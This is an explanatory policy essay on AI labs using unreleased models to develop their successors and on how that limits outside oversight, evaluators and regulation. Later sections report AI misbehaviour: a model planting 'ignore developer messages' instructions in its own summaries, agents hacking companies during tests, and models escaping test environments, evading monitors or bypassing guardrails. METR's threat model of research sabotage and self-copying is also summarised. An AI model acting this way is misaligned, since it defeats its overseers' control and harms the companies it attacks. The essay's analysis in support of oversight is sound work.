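# Closed-loop development of the most capable AI systems and society's ability to oversee and intervene

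## The argument and its terms

Closed-loop AI development means that a company uses its own unreleased AI models to build their successors, and nobody outside the company can examine the models or the work. For example, a company might finish training a model in March without announcing it or selling access. Its engineers then connect the model to their code and computers and have it work on the next one, writing training software, running experiments and grading the results. By August they have a better model, which takes over the job. Customers are still using a product from the previous winter, and most of what the public, independent researchers and governments know about the company's AI comes from that product.

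A company could do all this in good faith, and parts of it are ordinary business. Some researchers nonetheless conclude that people outside such a company will learn too little, too late, to oversee the work or change its course. Their conclusion depends on several separate claims, which can't be assessed until their terms are defined.

### Vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Internal deployment means making a model available for use only inside the company that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it similarly, as access or usage "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count a system as internally deployed only once it is functioning and doing useful work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*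 (2025) uses the phrase as an umbrella term for a provider's internal use of a model. A model that helps train its successor meets all of these definitions.

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, train and test AI systems. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still, and the human role shrinks. A company can automate much of its research without reaching recursive self-improvement, for instance if people still choose every goal and approve every training run. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which implies that partial forms exist.

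Oversight is the ability of people outside a company to find out what it is doing and judge whether it is acceptable. Intervention is their ability to change, delay or stop it. Either can exist without the other. For example, a regulator might know what a company is doing but have no legal power to act, and a government might be able to cut the electricity to a data center without knowing what runs there.

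The internal-external gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. People measure it in months or in capability, usually using a capability index for the latter, which merges many benchmark scores into a single scale. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version (AECI). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that when progress speeds up, the same gap in months becomes a larger gap in capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. If the pace has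 doubled, a six-month gap now represents as much progress as a twelve-month gap did before. Across METR's range, the equivalent earlier gap is about seven to seventeen months.

One remedy is an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Another is a waiting period, a set time during which a company may not use a newly trained model to develop a more capable one. According to Patel, Amodei has suggested starting with 60 to 90 days.

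### What a closed loop is not

People often conflate closed weights, secrecy, internal deployment and closed loops, and then mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most famous chatbots have closed weights, meaning the company keeps them on its own servers and sells access to the model. Millions of people can still question such a model and researchers can still test it, so closed weights alone do not shut anyone out in the sense that matters here.

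Secrecy concerns what a company tells people about a model, which is separate from who can use it. A company may keep quiet about how it trained a model that everyone can use, or be open about one that nobody outside the company can use. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) recounts that in the summer of 2025 outsiders knew OpenAI had a model with gold-medal performance on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that they would not get access to it for months.

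Internal deployment alone does not make a loop either. Stix and colleagues mention TestGen-LLM, which Meta used only internally, on Instagram and Facebook, and which outsiders know about from an academic paper. The tool wrote code for those products, not code to improve itself.

A development loop is closed when a company uses an unreleased model to work on its successor and nobody outside the company can examine the model or the process. Engineers use "closed loop" for any system that takes its own output back in as input. This loop does that too, but "closed" here means that outsiders have no access. A company that built its next model with one it already sells to the public would still have a loop, but outsiders could at least test that model.

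### The five premises

With the terms fixed, the argument goes like this.

1. Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, or instead of releasing them.
2. Those models do a growing share of the work of building their successors.
3. Much of what outsiders know about a model, and many of its developer's legal duties, follow release.
4. To intervene, outsiders need early knowledge, time to act on it, and leverage over the developer.
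5. Companies' own checks, and the outsiders they invite in, do not make up the loss.

Therefore, unless people outside the companies secure access to the models and the work, society's ability to oversee and intervene weakens.

"Weakens" here means relative to a world in which companies develop AI through public releases, which outsiders can test and complain about. The conclusion does not depend on the unreleased models being dangerous, and someone who thinks governments would intervene badly could accept it and welcome the change.

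The first half of premise 1 is hardly in dispute. Every major model spends months inside the company before release, and the guest commentary in AI Frontiers is right to add that this is mostly good, because companies use the time for safety testing. Companies track internal access and release separately, as a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* does for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Until recently, there was little evidence for the words "or instead of" in the premise. Then, on November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported worries inside both companies that some models were too dangerous ever to release. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release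 of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Such a pause does not by itself stop the company from using the models internally.

Premise 2 has to be settled by measurement, and the measurements are messy. It also separates this argument from a general complaint about corporate secrecy. A company that keeps a product to itself deprives the public of that product, but if the company also uses it to build the next generation, decisions that outsiders can't see determine which systems the public gets later, and when. Kwon and Casper make this point by calling internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment.

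For premise 3, Kwon and Casper list the sources of information that follow a release: market entry, user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage, and scrutiny by competitors. They write that internal deployment "generates no such signals", which is too strong. Mills had more than two dozen sources, and companies publish some information about their internal models. The legal half of the premise also has exceptions. Kwon and Casper themselves note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, explicitly address internal use. The premise still holds as a claim about "much" and "many", which is how it should be read.

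Premise 4 is about institutions rather than AI. If a legislature hears about a model in month six, but the developer replaced that model in month five, the legislature's information is already out of date.

Premise 5 is the most open to attack, and it is easy to forget that the argument needs it. Premises 1 to 4 establish only that outsiders lose something. Oversight might still improve overall if a competent evaluator inside the company sees more than even a thousand outside users could, and is free to report it. Few people would have raised this objection when Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025, because companies had seldom given evaluators that much access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, notes that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Since then, METR has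 worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to host a second group.

### Where the argument came from

That second group is Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception and the argument's main source. It published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, on April 17, 2025. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) credits earlier writers, among them METR in January 2025, with the point that testing a finished model shortly before release leaves too much out. *AI Behind Closed Doors* added a sustained case that the place to look was inside the company.

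*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced AI systems will first exist and do serious work inside the companies that build them, and may be used only there, while the governance of such use "appears absent". Apollo Research's summary of the paper includes a diagram of the feedback loop. Internal systems help to automate AI research, the research produces a more capable system, and the company deploys that system as a better researcher, which starts the cycle again. The paper's main concerns are loss of control and companies amassing power unseen.

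Stix and colleagues give two reasons why a company would forgo the revenue from releasing its best model. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labor, and a model that can stand in for them might turn hundreds of researchers into the equivalent of tens of millions. Income from selling access could look small by comparison. Second, if the first company to reach human-level general AI takes most of the market, selling a strong model gives rivals a tool for catching up.

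They argued from these incentives that little time was left to make policy. Several company heads were forecasting human-level AI in less than five years. If companies also started holding back their best models, the period in which lawmakers could see what they were regulating "may be closing soon".

The authors acknowledged that their evidence was thin. Their examples were two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. These examples show delays, but they do not show companies withholding models permanently or a model building its successor. Most of the forecasts came from people with a commercial interest in being believed.

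Twenty months on, the report's record is mixed. The window for action did not close at once, since two American states passed laws covering internal use before the end of 2025. The prediction that companies would release less has begun to come true at Anthropic, though the company cites safety, not the commercial advantage the report expected. The motive makes little difference to what outsiders can see, but it matters for the remedy. If a company withholds a model for safety, a rule requiring release would make it put out a model it considers unsafe.

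### Three hard cases

The definition of internal deployment turns on the word "exclusively", and it strains as soon as somebody outside gets partial access.

Suppose a company gives its best model only to a few partners. The *International AI Safety Report*, from which Stix and colleagues took their distinction, counts supply to private customers as external deployment, so this model is no longer internal. Yet very little has changed for the public. The developer chose the partners, who will test what their own businesses need, may be limited by contract in what they can say, and do not see the model being used to develop its successor. A related problem arises with Patel's proposal, which would have barred Anthropic from using its Mythos model for AI research unless Fable was also available to the public. The proposal assumes that people can learn about one model by using another, but how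 much they can learn depends on how alike the two are in practice. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards, and may have powers that no customer ever gets, such as launching training runs.

A company can also keep a model internal but give an outside evaluator access, as has already happened at Anthropic. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic explained there that it cannot publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR read a private version of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been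 low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgment the public has only because METR was given access.

The public does not have most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, though they could freely state their highest-level conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Lorica adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models. At OpenAI, under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six evaluators will work inside the company for four months. Their access will be limited, but they may explain the limits publicly.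 On a strict reading, neither company now runs a closed loop, because outsiders can examine part of it. But readers of METR's report still have to trust many claims they cannot check, and neither arrangement gives the public a way to stop what the companies are doing.

The last case is a developer that publishes its weights, but months late. Outsiders can then do more with the model than with any commercial product, because they can run it unobserved, take it apart and retrain it. They still do not get access to the process that made it, including the experiments and the logs of what the previous model did. The delay may also defeat the purpose of publishing. Suppose the developer publishes nine months after finishing each model and needs six months to build the next. On publication day the successor has already been at work for three months. If automation cuts the building time to three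 months, the developer has just finished the third successor by the time outsiders get the original model. For the purposes of premise 4, the loop is then nearly as closed as the one in the opening picture, even though the weights are public. A delay can be useful, as the AI Frontiers commentary suggests, if the developer lets security firms use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have it.

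Closure varies by who gets to look, whether they see only the model or also the work it does, how soon they see it, and how much they may disclose. Because a company can change one of these a lot without changing the others, arguing over whether its loop is "really" closed is not very useful. Premise 5 has to be tested against particular terms of access, such as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and the redactions that followed.

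## How much AI development already runs on unreleased models

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and produced the best public estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI development. The estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic kept most of the evidence secret. Premises 1 and 2 must therefore also rely on what the companies publish about themselves, what their employees tell reporters, and calculations from one of METR's charts.

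### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's own longer list of what they reviewed, which includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

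Anthropic invited the evaluators in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The planned sale gave the company some reason to welcome news that its research is speeding up. METR's staff had no such reason, and the result surprised them. Mowshowitz notes that they had not expected a large acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

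METR's main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes one way of analyzing the data, and trying others widens the range to 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

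When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores overstate their models' abilities and the comparison is misleading. METR did not choose between these explanations.

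The estimate also applies only to "well-specified" tasks, meaning those with clear answers. Lorica points out that nobody knows how well it carries over to messier work, which includes much research.

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles.

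Mowshowitz takes METR to be hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about how to put it together. The redacted evidence may therefore not all point the same way.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

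METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR says this estimate is very uncertain, and thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

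Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for the 80% were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra tried to calculate from the public figures alone how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the efficiency of the software that uses it, and AI assistance speeds up only the software. If the two had contributed equally to past growth, the pace of software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Cotra allows for a software speedup of two to three times.

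Next, software progress takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that

software progress = √(labor × experiment compute).

If experiment compute keeps to its old path, doubling software progress requires four times the labor, and tripling it requires nine times.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic employees informally report that using internal models makes them about twelve times as productive. This agreement is some evidence for the estimate, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and a different guess at any of the three steps would have changed the estimate a lot.

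Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. When researchers get faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, because ideas are worth little until somebody tests them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs hypothetically tripled, software progress would also triple, but the extra labor alone would have multiplied it by only 1.8, about 40% of the increase. After accounting for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI contributed less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration.

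This does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are a separate use of chips. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI also indirectly caused that part of the acceleration, and its role is larger than the percentage suggests. Tadepalli's argument matters more for forecasting. Under the same formula, a company that multiplied its research labor by ten without adding any computing power would get only about 3.5 times the software progress. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the loop even if AI took over all of the thinking.

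The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which it trains by trial and error to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited that speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly about a year later, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

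The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation fairly well, since the baseline would already include OpenAI's faster growth. METR also concedes that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025. The remaining dispute is about why the faster pace has lasted, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with that. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR's evidence rules out nostalgebraist's explanation.

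Even the existence of a lasting acceleration is easier to see from inside an AI company. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and that the rate of progress was the same before and after it. Internal models' scores make that argument hard to maintain. But nostalgebraist thinks the public scores are enough to show a change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well.

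Premise 2 is only that AI does a growing share of the work, so Tadepalli's objection doesn't refute it, and most of nostalgebraist's might not either. Anthropic has conceded something stronger. Cotra reports that the company wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it.

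### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nonetheless calculated that if the new code was as good and concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

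The later numbers are much larger. Infobae reported in October that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The two multiples may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, code output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and nobody thinks research sped up nearly that much. Code volume looks like a poor measure of research progress and is probably getting worse.

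The share of research that Claude leads is a more relevant figure. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact number is uncertain, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

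In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built its "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that, according to the company, agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

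The second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on November 18 and covers agent use, experiments, code and OpenAI's own capability index. Its results make the intern look less impressive. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An assistant that can sometimes complete several days' work is useful, but somebody has to check its output when it fails at more than half of these shorter tasks.

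*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), makes a general argument against forecasts of fast AI progress. Forecasters often use a model's benchmark scores to extrapolate the length of task it can complete. Naam compared such estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's real figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

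Naam took the Google numbers from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. That card and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) each describe that one model, whereas OpenAI's two posts cover OpenAI's research as a whole. No outside group has published anything on Google DeepMind comparable to METR's work at Anthropic. How much Google's unreleased models speed up its research is largely unknown.

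Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts of imminent full automation, but it is weaker evidence against premise 2. A company can get a lot of research out of agents that manage only short tasks by running thousands of them and having people assemble the results. That seems to be roughly how OpenAI works now. The company says people "still set our research priorities", choose which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It also expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than the individual measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

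As long as people make those decisions, outsiders can ask what they decided, and some employees know the answers. But human direction does not make the loop any less closed, because the people directing the unreleased agents still work in private.

None of the headline figures distinguish released models from unreleased ones. A line of code counts as Claude's whether a released or an unreleased version wrote it. The case that unreleased models do much of the development work is therefore indirect, and depends on who inside the company can use them and how much better they are than released models.

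### How far ahead the internal models are

METR's chart dates each internal model from "the date most Anthropic employees could use them", so these models were working tools for most of the company rather than experiments confined to a small team.

On the second, employees describe a large lead. Sources told Mills, for the Axios report of November 24, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Some said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic had also delayed the first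 stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. Neither spokesperson, as Mills reports their replies, disputed that the gap exists.

Anonymous sources can't show how large the gap between internal and public models is. The best available figure comes from Jacob Brinton's post *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, which argues that companies should be allowed to use only released models in their research. Brinton used the internal and public scores in METR's chart to calculate the difference for each day from late February to late September 2026. On average, Anthropic's best internal model was about 5 AECI points ahead of its best public one, or 5.4 points after accounting for a period when Anthropic withdrew its Fable model.

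Five points is hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores rise. dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 AECI points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. If scores rise in a straight line, a point means the same anywhere on the scale, and internal and public models improve at the same speed, then a lag between internal use and release hides the following amounts of progress.

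| Lag | AECI points at the earlier rate (15.3 a year) | AECI points at the recent rate (29 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 months | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 months | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 6 months | 7.6 | 14.5 |

Brinton's 5 points correspond to about two months of progress at the recent rate, or four months at the old one. This conversion depends on METR's ratio of 1.9. If the true speed-up was 1.5, the earlier rate was 19 points a year, and the middle column should be about a quarter higher.

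A company that always took three months to release a model would have been holding back about 4 points of progress two years ago and would be holding back 7 now, even if it had become no more secretive. To keep that amount constant, it would have to release models in about half the time, and halve the time again if the pace of progress doubled again. It is not clear that safety testing can speed up at that rate, since more capable models, if anything, take longer to test.

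Two months is a smaller lead than "far more powerful" suggests, but several things might explain the difference. Brinton's figure is an average. The gap grows while a company works in private and shrinks when it releases something, so on some days it was well above 5 points. Teams that got a model before most employees did also had a bigger lead than the chart shows. The calculation stops in September, two months before the Axios report. And an index built from tasks with clear answers may not capture what impresses employees, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

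However, some of the models counted as unreleased may be closely related to ones people can already buy. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models on the chart share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks these are different versions of the same underlying model.

Anthropic's pause on general releases could soon make this debate outdated. If the company stops releasing new advanced models but keeps improving its internal ones at 29 points a year, the gap between internal and released models will grow by about 2.4 points a month, or 7 points in three months. Outsiders would need new internal scores to confirm this. Brinton could calculate the earlier gap only because Anthropic let METR publish that chart.

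### Why a company would widen or narrow the gap

Patel, who wants to require public release before a model can help build its successor, expects the gap to grow even without a pause. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that contributes nothing to the next one. The company has to build filters against misuse, design a product, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but researchers don't need, such as designing PowerPoint slides. As AI becomes more useful in research, the company gives up more research progress for every week its staff spend on this work.

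Patel thinks AI is a year or two away from doing some office jobs from start to finish. If each new release visibly threatened another group of workers, a company might also keep its best models to itself to avoid public anger and a government response. This would add to the motive that Stix and colleagues described in 2025, that a research lead may be worth more than sales.

Revenue is the strongest pressure toward release. Research with AI is expensive, and Udinmwen reports that AI researchers are spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, one person would spend nearly $6 million over 250 working days. The money has to come from customers or investors, and investors will eventually want the company to have paying customers. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which suggests that these employees, at least,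 expect strong commercial pressure to release.

Competition also pushes companies to release their best models, as long as some rival is still releasing its own. A company that holds back its best model while a rival sells one nearly as good loses business and may gain little, because leads in this industry have been short. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI pulled ahead after its 2024 speed-up, and Anthropic then caught up. But if OpenAI and Anthropic both decide that their best models are too dangerous to sell, neither will lose many customers to the other, and they will compete over research instead.

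Recruitment can also give companies a reason to release models, since researchers want to work where the best models are and a successful launch advertises them. This autumn's mathematical results have weakened that incentive. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proofs for hundreds of other problems showed everyone in the field how good the unreleased models were, which gave anybody who wanted to use one a reason to apply for a job.

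## What outsiders learn from public release

When a company puts a model on sale, people with no ties to the company learn what the model can do and where it fails. Few of them are trying to oversee anything, and most don't need permission. Premise 3 depends on how much of this knowledge outsiders would lose if the company kept the model to itself.

| What release produces | Who uses it | What remains if the model stays inside |
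|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmark tests | Customers, forecasters, governments | Scores from the developer or a tester it chose |
| Academic study | Researchers and the officials they advise | Papers by the developer's own staff |
| User reports of failures | Other users, reporters, the developer | Reports from staff, usually to other staff |
| Security research | Businesses that rely on the model | Work by employees and contractors |
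| Journalism based on using the model | The public, legislators | Interviews, mostly anonymous |
| Rivals' scrutiny | Competing developers, investors | Rumor, and staff who change jobs |
| Safety documents at launch | Researchers, regulators, reporters | Whatever the developer must or wants to publish |

Benchmark scores are the information outsiders are most likely to get without a public release, because a company with a strong model wants people to know about it. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis before the public could use it. Carbon came only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and Mowshowitz (2026) conceded in *AI #192* that Carbon had largely invalidated a just-written review of Argon's safety documents by the same author.

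User reports are the source of outside information that suffers most when a model is used only inside the company that built it. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in a million conversations. If a hundred million people each have one conversation a day with it, about a hundred of them will see the problem daily, and some will post screenshots. If only five thousand employees use it, with twenty conversations a day each, one of them will see the problem about once every ten days and will probably tell a colleague.

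*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of a leaked investor letter, according to which roughly a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. Agents working in the background add to this internal use. If the figures are right, rare failures may now turn up quite often inside Anthropic, where only its staff would see them.

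Launch documents can contain bad news as well as good. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, the model can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended software and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that Astra was also very good at avoiding monitoring.

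Giving the model to a few selected outsiders recovers only part of what public release would teach. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on AI Futures Notes, the forecasting group AI Futures Project guesses that such limited access misses most of the benefits of public release, especially a wide awareness of what AI can do. The group offers no data, but a few users are less likely than the public to encounter rare failures, which supports the guess. The post also lists laws that attach duties to release, such as California's requirement that large developers publish risk assessments before they release a frontier model.

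### Safety tests tied to launch

In January 2025, the main AI companies' safety policies centered on testing models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this was too late. An AI model can harm people who never use it, even before anyone outside the company has heard of it. A car manufacturer can run crash tests any time before a car goes on sale because those tests protect the people who will ride in it.

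METR described several ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Thieves could steal its weights, and employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps as early as training, for instance by sabotaging AI research or copying itself to outside computers. A test just before launch catches none of this if the model has already been in use for months.

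METR considered these tests necessary but insufficient. It asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, monitor models inside the company, disclose how they manage the risks of nonpublic models, and protect whistleblowers better. It also acknowledged that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft.

According to AI Futures Notes, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and the public still could not use it four months later. At their recent rate of 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's models gain nearly 10 points in four months. If outsiders had to wait for the public release to test Mythos, they would be testing a model that had already had at least four months to contribute to its successors.

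Anthropic and OpenAI have moved some way toward what METR wanted. Anthropic now reports on the risks of its internal models and has let METR's staff in. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI has also begun to disclose misbehavior by models in training. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that in one case an unreleased model of the Astra family inserted instructions to ignore developer messages into summaries it wrote for its own later use. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

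Even a well-timed test can mislead if the company tests one setup and uses another. Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI raised this problem at a briefing in Washington on September 29 (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan said models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Judging from the summer's incidents, Chan thought the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

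OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

These admissions support a narrower claim than Chan's. Testers often have good reason to switch safeguards off, since they want to know what a model could do without them. The incidents do not show that models doing everyday research inside the companies also run without safeguards. Chan also hedged, calling missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some incidents without naming one. But outsiders have no way to find out how the models doing everyday research are set up, even from a launch document, which covers the customers' version.

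### What companies choose to publish

If a developer doesn't release a model publicly, it decides which of the model's results, incidents and measurements the public sees. Its selection can mislead people even if everything it publishes is true.

OpenAI disclosed six new incidents on September 16, 2026. Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from test environments or tried to avoid monitors. Many of these were not yet public.

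The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the larger one covers more than one company and includes tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehavior, as well as failed attempts. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. Still, readers could learn from six examples what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often.

Anthropic publishes rates for some unwanted behaviors. Its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs of an adversarial experiment where it could not finish the task any other way. A rate is more useful than a few anecdotes, but readers also need to know how many runs there were and how closely they resembled normal work.

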